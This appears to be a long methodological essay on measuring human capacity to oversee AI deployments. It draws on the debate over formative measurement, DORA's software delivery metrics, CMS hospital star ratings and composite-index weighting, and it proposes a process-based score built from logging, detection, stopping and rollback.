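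- With no measured effect of capacity, the analyst can estimate nothing about the inputs' influence.
- With one effect, such as the catch rate in a fraud drill, an ordinary regression gives the inputs' coefficients. It can't separate the causes of capacity that nobody listed from luck in the drill.
- With two effects whose errors are unrelated, the analyst can estimate every parameter, and can test the model too if it has at least two inputs.

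If the inputs explain 30% of the variance in one drill's results, the analyst can't tell whether the inputs are a poor guide to capacity or the drill is a poor measure of it. A second drill helps separate the two. Suppose it is equally good, the inputs also explain 30% of the variance in its results, and the two sets of results correlate at 0.5. Capacity then accounts for 50% of the variance in each drill. The listed inputs account for 30 of those 50 percentage points and unlisted causes for the other 20, so the inputs explain 60% of the variance in capacity.

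The MIMIC model of the invoice agents, with six inputs and three effects, comfortably meets the rule. Leaving aside the inputs' own variances and correlations, it has 12 parameters to estimate from 24 variances and covariances, which leaves 12 degrees of freedom for testing the model. Capacity also needs a unit, and Bollen and Bauldry suggest using the unit of the effect most closely related to it. If that effect is the fraud drill, a coefficient of 2 on reviewer hours means that an extra hour per 1,000 payments raises the expected catch rate by 2 percentage points.

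Finding enough deployments is harder. *The multiple indicator multiple cause model for cognitive neuroscience* tested such models on simulated samples of 200 to 500 people, and treated 200 as the recommended minimum. Few firms run 200 comparable deployments, so a regulator or an industry body would probably have to pool drill results across firms.

### The case against formative measurement

Edwards concludes that researchers should abandon formative models, on six grounds: dimensionality, internal consistency, identification, measurement error, construct validity and causality. Guyon (2018), in *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, reports that most authors now take a similar view. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) give the main defence in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators: A Minority Report*. They examine seven common criticisms and find three recurring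 mistakes: critics confuse causal-formative indicators with composites, argue in circles, or blame formative indicators for problems that all indicators have.

On dimensionality, Edwards compares a formative construct to a badly written survey question. If one question asks for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness, nobody can tell what a high rating refers to. Adding up three separate ratings brings the same ambiguity back. Knowing the coefficients doesn't cure it, because the variance of the construct also depends on how much each input varies. With two uncorrelated inputs and no disturbance,

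V(*η*) = *γ*₁²V(*x*₁) + *γ*₂²V(*x*₂)

Suppose log quality and reviewer hours both have a coefficient of 1. In a sector where log quality has a variance of 9 and hours a variance of 1, log quality accounts for 90% of the variance in capacity. In another sector, where nearly everyone has good logs, log quality has a variance of 0.25 and hours still have a variance of 1, so log quality accounts for 20%.

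Bollen and Diamantopoulos reject the claim that several dimensions are a liability. They seem to be right about an ability that exists apart from its inputs. Rainfall explains most of the variation in wheat yields in some regions and little in others, but "yield" means the same thing in both. The objection to several dimensions is much stronger against a composite, which does not exist apart from its components. If a regulator publishes a readiness score, a one-point gap may mostly reflect differences in logs in one sector and differences in staffing in another.

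Random error is the practical difficulty with internal consistency. Reliability statistics such as Cronbach's alpha rise with the correlations among the items, so they can't be used to check causes that needn't correlate. Edwards adds that the formative equation assumes error-free inputs. That is nearly true of a log delay timed by a machine, but not of a clerk's score on a test of payment rules. If 30% of the variance in those scores is random error and the scores are unrelated to the other inputs, the model will understate the effect of knowledge of the rules by 30%.

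Bollen and Diamantopoulos consider this criticism flawed, and Edwards's own remedy suggests that the problem can be fixed. The analyst puts a latent variable behind each imperfect input and either measures that variable more than once, say with two versions of the test, or fixes the input's reliability at a plausible value. Hardin (2017), in *A call for theory to support the use of causal-formative indicators*, finds much of the defence convincing but still asks how researchers can establish the reliability of such indicators.

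Edwards also complains that identification forces researchers to add effects that their theory doesn't need. For instance, a study of how stress affects health would have to measure consequences of health even if the theory stopped at health. This complaint is fair for some research, but it has little force here because the invoice firm's board already wants to know about an overseer's ability to catch a planted fraud.

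### Parts, causes and measures

The most fundamental objection is about causality. Edwards points out that a measure is only a recorded score. An auditor's rating of the log doesn't help a clerk catch fraud, though the log does. And if logs and stop buttons are *parts* of capacity, they can't also be causes of it, because a cause and its effect must be separate.

*Material and Efficient Cause Interpretations of the Formative Model* (Lee, Cadogan and Chamberlain, 2014) puts this in Aristotle's terms. Bricks are the material cause of a wall, and the bricklayer is its efficient cause. A total advertising budget is made up of television, radio and newspaper spending, so there is nothing left over for an error term to represent. Hunger produces frustration but is not part of it. The paper argues that the literature on formative models mixes the two kinds of cause, and that only the material kind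 should be called "formative".

Bollen and Diamantopoulos answer that constructs exist independently of their measures and that theory has to determine which way causation runs, and Hardin agrees with both points. On the definition used here, oversight capacity is an ability, and a searchable log helps to produce it, as hunger produces frustration. A model in which the capacity has causes and a disturbance is therefore coherent. Lee and colleagues would object only to calling this model formative measurement. For them, a MIMIC model describes what influences an attribute, and the attribute is measured by its effects.

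Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015) go further in *Calling Models With Causal Indicators “Measurement Models” Implies More Than They Can Deliver*, arguing that once an analyst has a correct set of effects, removing the causes from the model doesn't change the latent variable, so the causes contribute nothing to measuring it. The causes may still be worth studying for their own sake.

If the invoice firm computes its capacity from published coefficients and its own log delay, staffing and stop mechanism, the score it reports is a forecast of how its overseers would perform. In the example with two drills, that forecast would miss 40% of the differences between deployments, even with perfectly estimated coefficients. Only a drill at the firm would provide evidence about what the forecast misses, including whether its clerks dare to stop payments.

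Hardin raises two problems with that remainder. A causal-formative model is supposed to include every cause of the construct, but researchers know that some are probably missing. The disturbance then mixes influences that belong to the construct's definition with others that don't. At the invoice firm, it might contain both the clerks' courage, which is part of their ability to intervene, and a lucky staffing decision made years ago. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) took up Hardin's questions in *Notes on Measurement Theory for Causal-Formative Indicators*, but a firm can't use a statistical formula to identify the causes it forgot, though it might learn of them through interviews after a failed drill.

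### When the choice of outcome changes the construct

Without drills, an analyst has to identify the model with the outcomes already on record. In an invented example, a regulator has data on stop speed, log quality and reviewer expertise at several hundred deployments. The three inputs are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. One analyst weights the inputs to best predict which deployments avoid outages, and a colleague weights them to best predict which avoid discriminatory decisions.

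| Input | Weight fitted to avoiding outages | Weight fitted to avoiding discriminatory decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop speed | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Log quality | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reviewer expertise | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The pattern is plausible because a fast stop can contain a failing system but does little about bias that nobody can see in a single case. A deployment scores +0.4 with the first set of weights and −0.4 with the second if its logs are average, its stop mechanism is one standard deviation faster than average and its reviewers are one standard deviation less expert than average. A deployment with slow stops and expert reviewers gets the opposite scores. If both analysts label their results "oversight capacity", the regulator will have two contradictory rankings.

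This is *interpretational confounding*, in which the meaning a variable acquires in estimation differs from the one the researcher gave it. Edwards quotes Heise's 1972 warning that such a construct is simply "the composite that best predicts the dependent variable in the analysis". Howell, Breivik and Wilcox argued in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement* (2007) that the problem is particularly relevant to formative measures. Edwards's objection about construct validity follows from this problem, since the same inputs can look strongly related to the construct with one set of outcomes and weakly related with another.

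Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, replied that the confounding comes from a misspecified model. If there is a single capacity, the coefficients should keep the same ratios for every outcome, as in the MIMIC model of the invoice agents. Bainter and Bollen (2014), in *Interpretational Confounding or Confounded Interpretations of Causal Indicators?*, tested this in a simulation, where the true model is known, and found that the coefficients were stable when the model was correctly specified. Bollen and Diamantopoulos add that the same confounding can occur with reflective indicators.

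Rhemtulla and colleagues accept the simulation result but think it understates the role of the effects. A researcher who uses correct effects has already fixed the meaning of the latent variable, so the causes cannot distort it. Howell and colleagues had objected earlier, in *Is Formative Measurement Really Measurement?*, that the kind of misspecification Bollen describes will usually go undetected in practice.

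An analyst's chance of detecting it depends on the data. With only one outcome, an analyst can't test for it. The inputs explain the same share (35%) of both outcomes in the table, so a single capacity would give the same coefficients in both columns. With 200 deployments, the gap of 0.4 for stop speed is about five times its standard error, assuming that whatever else affects one outcome is unrelated to whatever else affects the other. With 20 deployments it is only 1.4 times, which an analyst could easily dismiss as noise. Howell and colleagues' pessimism therefore looks justified for most data that a single firm could gather, but less so for a large pooled sample.

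Bollen and Bauldry resolve much of the dispute by distinguishing composites from causes. A composite's weights can change with the outcome, since its purpose is to summarise several predictors of that outcome. The regulator could therefore use both sets of weights if it called one score "outage readiness" and the other "fairness readiness", but it couldn't present both sets as causal effects on one capacity.

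A better choice of outcomes would avoid some of the trouble. Rhemtulla and colleagues distinguish effect indicators, which measure the construct, from dependent variables, which the construct merely influences. Two effect indicators should be unrelated once the construct is held fixed, but two dependent variables may still be related for other reasons. Outages and discriminatory decisions are dependent variables. Both probably become rarer when a firm buys a better AI model, even if its overseers contribute nothing. If they are modeled as effect indicators of capacity, whatever they have in common will be attributed to the overseers, and the resulting estimate might measure the quality of the AI instead. Drills that plant the same faults at every firm are much less exposed to this problem.

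### VanderWeele's objection to both models

So far, both sides have assumed that there is one capacity to estimate. VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, argues that this assumption is usually false for both reflective and formative models. Reflective models assume that a single hidden quantity produces the indicators and affects later outcomes, while formative models assume that the indicators combine into a single quantity that affects those outcomes. In VanderWeele's view, the underlying reality nearly always has several dimensions, which can have different effects.

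The main example is social integration. Chang and colleagues, whose work VanderWeele cites, followed 76,362 American nurses from 1992 to 2014. They scored each nurse on religious attendance, community groups, close friends and marital status, and added up the scores. The most integrated quarter developed coronary heart disease at a rate 21% lower than the least integrated quarter, after adjustment for age, education, blood pressure and other factors. When they analyzed the four components separately, nurses who attended religious services more than once a week had an 18% lower rate, while the estimates for the other three components were all close to no difference. These data therefore give little reason to expect that joining a community group such as a choir would protect a lonely patient's heart, although the result for the combined score might suggest it.

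VanderWeele acknowledges that the associations may still be confounded, and that the other components may matter for other outcomes, such as happiness. Even so, the example is hard to reconcile with a single quantity called social integration through which all four components have their effect, because each of them should then be associated with heart disease to some degree.

Factor analysis can't establish the assumption. A one-factor model may reproduce the correlations among the indicators well even if the factor has no effects and the indicators act on the outcome directly. VanderWeele therefore distinguishes the *basic* model, which describes only how the indicators relate to the factor, from the *structural* model, in which every effect passes through the factor. An analyst can test the structural model by checking whether each indicator is associated with later outcomes in proportion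 to its loading. A well-known five-item scale of life satisfaction failed such a test. Four of its items were associated with mortality, but there was effectively no evidence that the fifth was.

VanderWeele interprets the coefficient on a score with no single quantity behind it by drawing on work on treatments that come in several versions. A score of 2 instead of 1 is a mixture of all the ways in which deployments gained that point, and the coefficient averages their effects. Suppose a score gives one point each for a searchable log, a fast stop and a second reviewer, and only the log reduces fraud losses, by €10,000 a year. If 60% of the deployments with an extra point earned it with the log, the average saving per point is €6,000. But no individual deployment saves €6,000 from an extra point, and a firm that bought a fast stop because of this average would save nothing.

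The argument is less damaging to a score used as an outcome. If a regulator values the three components equally and wants to know whether its guidance improved them, their average is a reasonable summary, and using it does not require assuming that the average causes anything. The argument is a bigger problem for a firm that expects raising the score to improve other outcomes, because that treats the average as a cause.

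VanderWeele's objection also applies to drills, since overseers may have separate capacities for different kinds of fault. This is probably the most serious objection for oversight, because it would hold even if every statistical objection to formative models were answered.

### What a measurer could do

Under VanderWeele's approach, someone measuring oversight would first define capacity, then derive indicators from that definition, and then examine each indicator, or each group of closely related ones, against each outcome. Edwards similarly recommends that when a construct is only a label for its parts, researchers drop it and study the parts jointly. For the invoice firm, that means reporting inputs and drill results separately, as suggested earlier, with a line for each. The firm loses the convenience of a single number. Estimating each input's effect would also take a lot of data, but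 the firm can publish the separate lines without estimating anything.

Bollen and Diamantopoulos's position leads to fitting a MIMIC model to pooled drills and checking whether its coefficients change with the drill. Edwards would accept much the same design if the inputs had latent variables of their own and the effects described capacity directly. An industry body could strengthen the design by giving a better log to a randomly chosen half of its members first. Kruasom lists experimental variation among the kinds of evidence that can distinguish models that fit equally well, and here it would show whether better logs raise the catch rate or are merely more common at well-run firms. If the log raised the catch rate for fraud but not for duplicates, the body should fit a separate model for each.

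Lee and colleagues would have the measurer declare a composite. The steps are to name the components, state the weights and the rule for combining them, and compute the score, without using any effects to choose the weights. Rhemtulla and colleagues note that a fixed weighting scheme rules out interpretational confounding, since no outcome can shift the weights. The measurer can still allow for error in the components. If *r* is the score's reliability, its error variance is

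(1 − *r*) × V(*C*)

Lee and colleagues illustrate this with three components whose reliabilities average 0.75, which would make a quarter of the score's variance error. (The simple average is exact only for uncorrelated components with equal variances. If they correlate positively and their errors don't, the score is more reliable than that.)

A declared composite measures how far a deployment meets the definition. The claim that deployments meeting the definition stop more frauds is separate. Anyone proposing such a composite would have to justify its components and weights without appealing to a good statistical fit.

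The choice depends mostly on who is measuring. The invoice firm has one deployment and can't estimate any of these models, so it should keep the dimensions separate and run drills. A regulator with several hundred comparable deployments could try a MIMIC model, but should expect that the data may not support a single capacity. A buyer who needs a pass mark for a contract will probably want a composite, but should also ask for the components, because two suppliers with the same total may fail in very different ways.

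## Software delivery metrics and hospital star ratings: one factor fitted to unlike measures

Two large measurement programmes, one for software teams and one for American hospitals, tried to treat a set of unlike measures as effects of a single hidden variable. Each had data on thousands of teams or hospitals, far more than anyone measuring oversight is likely to have soon. Both eventually changed their approach.

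### DORA's four metrics

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that Google now owns, surveys software professionals about how their teams release and maintain software. Its first study, Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), drew on more than 9,200 responses. The researchers wanted a "latent construct" for what they then called IT performance, and they started with four metrics:

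- deployment frequency, or how often a team releases changes;
- lead time, from finishing a change to running it in production;
- mean time to recover from a failure;
- change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure.

Change fail rate did not correlate significantly with the other three metrics, so the researchers left it out of the construct. Metrics that are effects of one construct should also respond to the same influences, but change fail rate apparently differed from the others. Version control, which keeps past versions of code and settings, was among the top practices correlated with each of the other three, but no specific practice correlated with change fail rate.

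Puppet Labs ran further tests before settling on the three measures, but with only three, the fit of a one-factor model is uninformative, as explained earlier. Dropping the measure that didn't fit also removed the best chance of finding out that the model was wrong.

Change fail rate soon returned, and by 2015 DORA had sorted the metrics into throughput (deployment frequency and lead time) and stability (recovery time and change fail rate), according to *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026). This grouping is intuitive, since a service that recovers quickly seems stable. It also supported DORA's best-known finding, that teams don't have to trade speed for stability. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported that high performers did better on all four metrics.

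The fourth metric, change fail rate, still didn't follow the same pattern as the others. In 2016, it was typically 31–45% among medium performers but only 16–30% among low performers. Forsgren and colleagues suggested that medium performers might have been rebuilding old systems and neglecting repairs, but said their research didn't conclusively explain the result.

Some of the trouble may have come from the survey question, which made respondents choose from six bands. The lowest band was 0–15%, so a team with a 1% failure rate gave the same answer as one with 14%. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023* (2023) replaced the bands with a slider from 0% to 100% and found that the metric had better statistical properties. A low correlation can therefore mean that two measures have different causes or that one of them is too crude.

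The 2023 report also redefined recovery time. The old question covered any incident that affected users, so it mixed bad releases with events such as an earthquake at a data centre. The new one, "failed deployment recovery time", covers only failures that follow a change to production. DORA wanted to compare similar failures and expected the narrower metric to align better with the other three. Comparing similar failures is a good reason for the change, because recovery time after an earthquake is weak evidence of how well a team releases software. Better alignment would be a poor reason on its own. An invoice firm might also get stronger correlations if it stopped counting faults caused by outside fraudsters, but its latency figure would then omit the faults that worry its board most.

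### The 2024 split

Ten years after the first study, DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2024* described change fail rate as "strongly correlated" with the other three metrics, but reported that the four still failed statistical tests for combining them into one factor. Metrics can be strongly correlated without having the pattern of correlations that a one-factor model requires.

DORA suspected that change fail rate was a proxy for rework, so it asked how many of a team's deployments in the past six months were unplanned fixes for bugs that users had noticed. The answers went together with change fail rate, and DORA split its metrics into two new factors:

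| Factor | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Throughput | Deployment frequency, lead time, failed deployment recovery time |
| Stability (Harvey calls it "instability") | Change fail rate, rework rate |

Recovery time had moved to the throughput measures. This makes some sense because a team often repairs a bad release by making another release, with the same tools and approvals as any other change. A team that can release in an hour can usually release a repair in an hour too, however often its releases fail.

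The move weakens some of the evidence that speed and stability go together. Recovery time was the only stability metric in the 2014 construct and in *A Taxonomy of Software Delivery Performance Profiles* (Forsgren, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020), which surveyed 7,522 professionals and found that throughput and stability moved together. If recovery time measures speed, these results mostly show that teams that are fast at one thing are fast at another. Other DORA studies still support the claim, because they included change fail rate and found that the best teams had low rates. But in the 2024 study, more than half of the teams performed at different levels on throughput and stability.

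In DORA's 2024 performance levels, the "high" group was faster than the "medium" group but had a higher change fail rate, 20% compared with 10%. *DORA Report 2024* (2024), by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, reports Harvey's clarification that the metrics still correlate within each group, although the comparison between groups was unexpected. DORA acknowledged that it had chosen to call the faster group "high", and that whether speed or fewer failures is better depends on the service and its users. According to RedMonk (2025), DORA replaced the levels with archetypes in 2025.

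The new stability factor has its own weakness because its two metrics, the failure rate and the rework rate, partly count the same events. Suppose a team makes 100 planned deployments, 10 of them fail, and it fixes each failure with one unplanned deployment. Of its 110 deployments, 10 failed and 10 were rework, so both rates are 9.1%. If every team worked like this, the two rates would correlate perfectly, because each failure would add one to both counts. Real teams also fix bugs that didn't come from a failed deployment, so the overlap is only partial, but it still makes the correlation weaker evidence of a common cause.

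### How correlations set the weights in hospital ratings

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, began publishing overall hospital ratings of one to five stars in 2016. It sorted its measures into seven groups, such as mortality, readmission and safety of care, and fitted a latent variable model to each group. The safety model assumed that one hidden quality influenced every safety measure, as in the reflective equation introduced earlier.

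Such a model gives more weight to measures that share more variance with the rest of their group. In the textbook version with standardised measures and unrelated errors, the weight of measure *i* in the estimated score is proportional to

*λ*ᵢ / (1 − *λ*ᵢ²)

where *λ*ᵢ is its loading. The denominator is the variance that the factor doesn't explain, so the weight grows very quickly as the loading approaches 1. A loading of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.67, while a loading of 0.99 gives about 50.

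Weighting measures this way would make sense if infections, falls and surgical complications all reflected one underlying level of safety, because the measure most closely tied to that level would be the most precise reading of it. But these events happen to different patients, often under the care of different staff. Correlation then shows only which measures resemble one another, not which harms matter most to patients.

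### Rush loses two stars

In the first few releases, the safety measure with the most weight was PSI-90, a composite of patient safety problems and adverse events. Chicago Booth's *A Problem with Hospital Ratings* reports that when CMS prepared its July 2018 ratings, the correlations in the new data had shifted, and complications from hip and knee surgery became the dominant measure. These operations involve far fewer patients than PSI-90 covers, and some hospitals may not perform them.

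Rush University Medical Center in Chicago had five stars. According to the data, it had improved in many areas, but the preview of the new ratings gave it three stars. After hospitals protested, CMS delayed publication until February and changed the ratings so that PSI-90 dominated again. Rush ended up with four stars.

The formula above can give a single measure almost all the weight even when the data look unremarkable. In an invented group of eight measures, one correlates at 0.14 with each of the other seven, and those seven correlate with one another at only 0.02. The fitted loadings are about 0.99 for the first measure and 0.14 for the rest, which gives the first measure 98% of the weight. If the correlations among the other seven rise from 0.02 to 0.04, its share falls to about 48%. CMS's model was more elaborate, so the example illustrates the mechanism rather than the weights used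 in the actual hospital ratings.

Dan Adelman, the Chicago Booth professor whose criticisms the article reports, accepts that taking the weights from the data avoids the risk of bias from agency staff setting each one by hand. But using correlations to set the weights is also a choice, and it left hospitals unable to tell what to improve. Adelman compares it to a teacher who sets the weights for quizzes and papers at the end of the semester, based on how the students performed.

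Adelman also points out that a hospital could improve on every measure and still lose stars. Suppose it scores 2.0 on one measure and −0.5 on another, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, for a total of 1.75. The next year it improves to 2.1 and −0.4, but the weights swap, and its total drops to −0.15.

In a document on the ratings, CMS (2017) had already listed "negative loadings" among the topics it was re-evaluating. A measure with a negative loading lowers a hospital's score when the hospital does better on it. The return to PSI-90 also drew criticism. The Federation of American Hospitals, a trade association, argued in *CMS Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating* (2019) that PSI-90 and its components had reliability and validity problems, and that neither of two proposed regroupings of the measures achieved balanced loadings. Hospitals have an interest in such disputes, but a high loading doesn't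 show that a measure is valid.

### The change to simple averages

In September 2020, an expert panel convened by the National Quality Forum, a health care standards organisation, supported replacing the latent variable model with a simple average, according to NQF (2020). CMS adopted the change in its final rule on hospital outpatient payment for 2021, published in the Federal Register on 29 December 2020. Each group score is now a simple average of the hospital's measures in that group, according to CMS (2020). The rule also merged three process-of-care groups into one, leaving five groups.

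Under the new method, a measure's weight no longer depends on its correlations with other measures, and a hospital can calculate the effect of an improvement with simple arithmetic. But the weight does depend on how many measures the hospital reports. If one measure worsens by one standard deviation by chance, the group score falls by 0.125 for a hospital that reports eight measures in that group, and by 0.33 for one that reports only three. The American Hospital Association's *Understanding CMS' Changes to Hospital Overall Star Ratings* (2022) warns that ratings remain volatile for hospitals that report fewer measures, especially small rural ones.

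CMS also kept k-means clustering, which sorts hospitals into five star levels by grouping similar scores. Because the boundaries depend on every hospital's results, a hospital can still lose a star when its own score hasn't changed. DORA also used cluster analysis to set its performance levels, and those boundaries moved from year to year too.

### Four measures and an unstable winner

The switch from PSI-90 to hip and knee surgery is easier to follow in an example with four measures. Suppose an industry body scores deployments on log speed (1), log completeness (2), halt speed (3) and rollback speed (4), all standardised so that higher is better. The two log measures correlate at 0.60, the halt and rollback measures at 0.65, and every other pair at zero.

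The body then computes the first principal component, the weighted sum with the largest variance when the squared weights add up to 1. This method is simpler than CMS's, but it also favours shared variance. For two standardised measures with a positive correlation *r*, the best such sum weights both equally and has a variance of 1 + *r*. The largest variance is therefore 1.60 for the log pair and 1.65 for halt and rollback speed. Because the two pairs are uncorrelated, any sum that mixes them has a variance below 1.65, so the first component puts all its weight on halt and rollback speed.

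Consider a deployment with excellent logs (+2 on both log measures) and slow halts and rollbacks (−1 on both).

| Log correlation | Halt–rollback correlation | Weights on measures 1, 2, 3, 4 | Deployment's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0, 0, 0.71, 0.71 | −1.4 |
| 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 | +2.8 |
| Any | Any | 0.25 each (simple average) | +0.5 |

If one correlation rises by 0.06, this deployment moves from well below average to far above it, although nothing about the deployment has changed. A fall in the other correlation from 0.65 to 0.59 would have the same effect. Chance could easily produce such a reversal. In a sample of 200 deployments, the weaker pair would appear stronger about one time in five, and accidental correlations between the pairs would distort the weights further.

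The weights are unstable because the measures share no common factor. If every log measure also correlated at 0.30 with every halt and rollback measure, the weights would be about 0.49 on each log measure and 0.51 on each of the others, and raising the correlation among the log measures to 0.66 would hardly change them. An analyst can also spot the problem in advance by checking how much variance each component explains. In the original example, the first component explains 41% and the second 40%, which strongly suggests that the data contain two factors of similar size.

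### The same mistakes with latency, rollback and logs

A regulator measuring oversight could easily repeat DORA's first step. Suppose it collects four measures from several hundred deployments: halt speed, rollback speed, log quality and the share of planted errors that overseers catch. The first three probably correlate, because firms with good automation tend to have all of them. The catch rate depends more on the overseers' attention and knowledge, so it might not correlate with the rest. If the regulator drops it, a one-factor model will fit the other three perfectly, but the resulting "oversight capacity" score will mostly measure automation, and a firm whose overseers catch no planted errors could rank first.

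DORA's later response to its outlier, change fail rate, is a better model. It kept reporting the metric, improved the question, and added a second metric to see whether the two belonged together. The regulator could likewise add a drill with a different kind of planted error and check whether the two catch rates form a factor of their own. The drills should be separate because two measures from the same drill, such as the catch rate and the share of faults stopped within 10 minutes, would correlate partly by construction, much as change fail rate and rework rate do.

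Recovery time also shows that a metric's name can mislead. Intervention latency could mislead a regulator in the same way if it mostly reflects the speed of a firm's halt tools, which is another reason to time each stage of an intervention separately.

The problem with the hospital ratings is a particular risk for logs, because one piece of software may determine most of the seven dimensions of log availability. If the seven log measures correlate with one another at 0.5, and with neither latency nor rollback, the first principal component consists entirely of logs. A firm with perfect logs and irrevocable payments would then score very well. A simple average of all nine measures would only partly fix this, since logs would still have 78% of the weight. Averaging the log measures first, then averaging the result with latency and rollback, would reduce the weight of logs to a third, though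 that weight would still need to be justified.

The regulator should also be wary of sorting deployments into levels by cluster analysis, because the "fast" group would be fast only compared with that year's other deployments. Even that group might be too slow to stop a fraud within 10 minutes.

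## Combining the proxies into one score

To get a single oversight score, someone has to put latency, rollback and logs on a common scale, decide how much each counts, and choose a rule for combining them. The choice of rule alone can change which deployment comes first. Suppose an industry body has scored three deployments from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with a high latency score meaning fast intervention:

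| Deployment | Latency | Rollback | Logs | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the three deployments C, A, B. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, ranks them C, B, A. The minimum ranks them B, C, A. Deployment B therefore ranks last, second or first depending on the method, even though its scores stay the same.

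### Putting the proxies on a common scale

Latency is measured in minutes and rollback as the share of money recovered, so the body has to convert them to a common scale before combining them. This step is called normalisation, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes nine ways of doing it.

A common way to put proxies on the same scale is min–max scaling, which gives the best deployment in the sample 1, the worst 0, and the others a score in proportion. With latencies of 5, 20 and 65 minutes, the scores are 1, 0.75 and 0. If a fourth deployment with a latency of 605 minutes is added, the original three score 1, 0.975 and 0.9. Their latencies haven't changed, but their scores are now nearly the same.

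Standardisation subtracts the sample mean and divides by the standard deviation. This gives every indicator the same spread, but it can't show general progress, because the standardised scores would stay the same if every deployment halved its latency. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, add that it may work poorly when a few values are extreme, which is usual for latencies.

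For oversight, a fixed outside reference is probably better than either. The share of faults that overseers stop within the time available, P(*T* ≤ *W*), already runs from 0 to 1, and its meaning doesn't depend on which other firms are in the sample. The same is true of the share of harm that a firm can undo.

The scale also limits how the scores can be combined. Standardised scores can be negative, which rules out a geometric mean. Min–max scaling gives the worst deployment on each indicator a zero, which makes that deployment's geometric mean zero regardless of its other scores.

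### What a weight means

In a weighted arithmetic mean, the weights determine how much gain on one proxy offsets a loss on another. With equal weights, a deployment can lose 0.3 on rollback, gain 0.3 on latency and keep the same score. The OECD warns that people usually choose weights to express importance, although they function as rates of substitution.

There is no neutral way to choose the weights. Weighting all indicators equally is also a choice, and taking weights from correlations caused the trouble with the hospital ratings. Another method is to have experts divide 100 points among the indicators. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) describes how the index's first edition used this method, giving 80 points to government frameworks and actions and 20 to non-state actors. The current edition keeps the same logic but has new categories, with 60% for AI policy, 10% for civil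 society and 30% for enabling conditions.

Experts may also disagree too much for an average of their weights to mean anything. In *Weighting methods*, Kovacic describes a panel of 42 experts who set weights for a measure of rural poverty. The Chinese experts held very different views from the others on ten of the measure's components, and Kovacic advises caution in averaging such judgements.

A weighted sum also assumes what the OECD calls preference independence, meaning that the rate at which one indicator can replace another doesn't depend on the remaining indicators. Oversight violates this assumption. Stopping the system faster is worth a lot when payments are final, much less when the bank can return them, and nothing when nobody notices the fault. No choice of weights can solve this, because a weighted sum uses the same rate for each pair of indicators in every case.

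### Compensation and floors

An arithmetic mean is fully compensatory: a high score on one indicator can make up for a low score on another. The OECD gives the example of one country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 and another with four scores of 6. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. A geometric mean also increases more when the weakest score improves than when a stronger score improves by the same amount. Raising deployment A's log score from 0.1 to 0.2 would increase its geometric mean by 26%, while raising its latency score from 0.9 to 1 would increase it by less than 4%.

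Another rule in the handbook, based on an idea that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, compares deployments in pairs by majority vote. In each pair, the deployment that is ahead on more indicators wins. Weights do express importance here, because each indicator's weight is its number of votes. With equal weights, the rule ranks the three deployments C, A, B. Deployment A beats B by two votes to one even though A's logs are almost useless, because the rule ignores the size of each lead. The literature calls this rule non-compensatory, but a deployment with one disastrous weakness can still win.

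The minimum gives that protection, but it ignores every score except the lowest, so a deployment with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.59 would rank below B. Measurement error also biases the minimum downward. If a deployment's true scores are all 0.6 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1, its lowest measured score will average about 0.52.

One compromise is to set a floor, a threshold that a deployment must reach on an indicator before its average counts. A floor is justified when nothing else in the system can substitute for what the indicator measures, the threshold has some basis outside the score, and the measurement is precise enough to separate a pass from a fail. Logging is a good candidate because overseers usually can't act on a fault that was never recorded.

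Rollback is a worse candidate for a floor. A floor of 0.5 on every indicator would fail deployment C for its rollback score of 0.4. But if C's latency score means that its overseers stop 95% of the faults they notice before those faults do damage, there is little left to undo. Stopping and undoing faults are partial substitutes, so a sensible rule should let a high score on one partly offset a low score on the other.

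### A rule derived from the process

Following a single fault through the firm gives such a rule. Let *L* be the probability that the fault appears in a log the overseers can use, *D* the probability that someone notices it if it does, and *F* the probability that they then stop it in time. If they don't, *R* is the probability that they can reverse it afterwards. The chance that the firm averts or undoes the fault is

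*L* × *D* × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *R*]

Logging and noticing multiply because both have to happen. Stopping and reversing sit together in the bracket because either is enough.

Suppose the invoice firm has *L* = 0.9, *D* = 0.6, *F* = 0.5 and *R* = 0.8. The bracketed term is 0.9, so the score is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.486.

| Change | Chance that a fault is averted or undone |
|---|---|
| None | 0.486 |
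| Perfect logs, stopping and rollback (*L*, *F* and *R* all 1) | 0.600 |
| *D* alone rises to 0.75 | 0.608 |
| *D* alone rises to 0.9 | 0.729 |

Raising the share of logged faults that clerks notice from three-fifths to three-quarters would improve the firm's score more than buying flawless tools. The score can never exceed *D*, which the firm has to estimate with seeded faults or audits.

The formula also gives the proxies different relative weights depending on their current values. At the firm's current values, raising *D* by 0.1 adds 0.081 to the result, compared with 0.054 for *L*, 0.027 for *R* and 0.011 for *F*. If the firm could reverse nothing, raising *F* by 0.1 would add 0.054, about five times as much.

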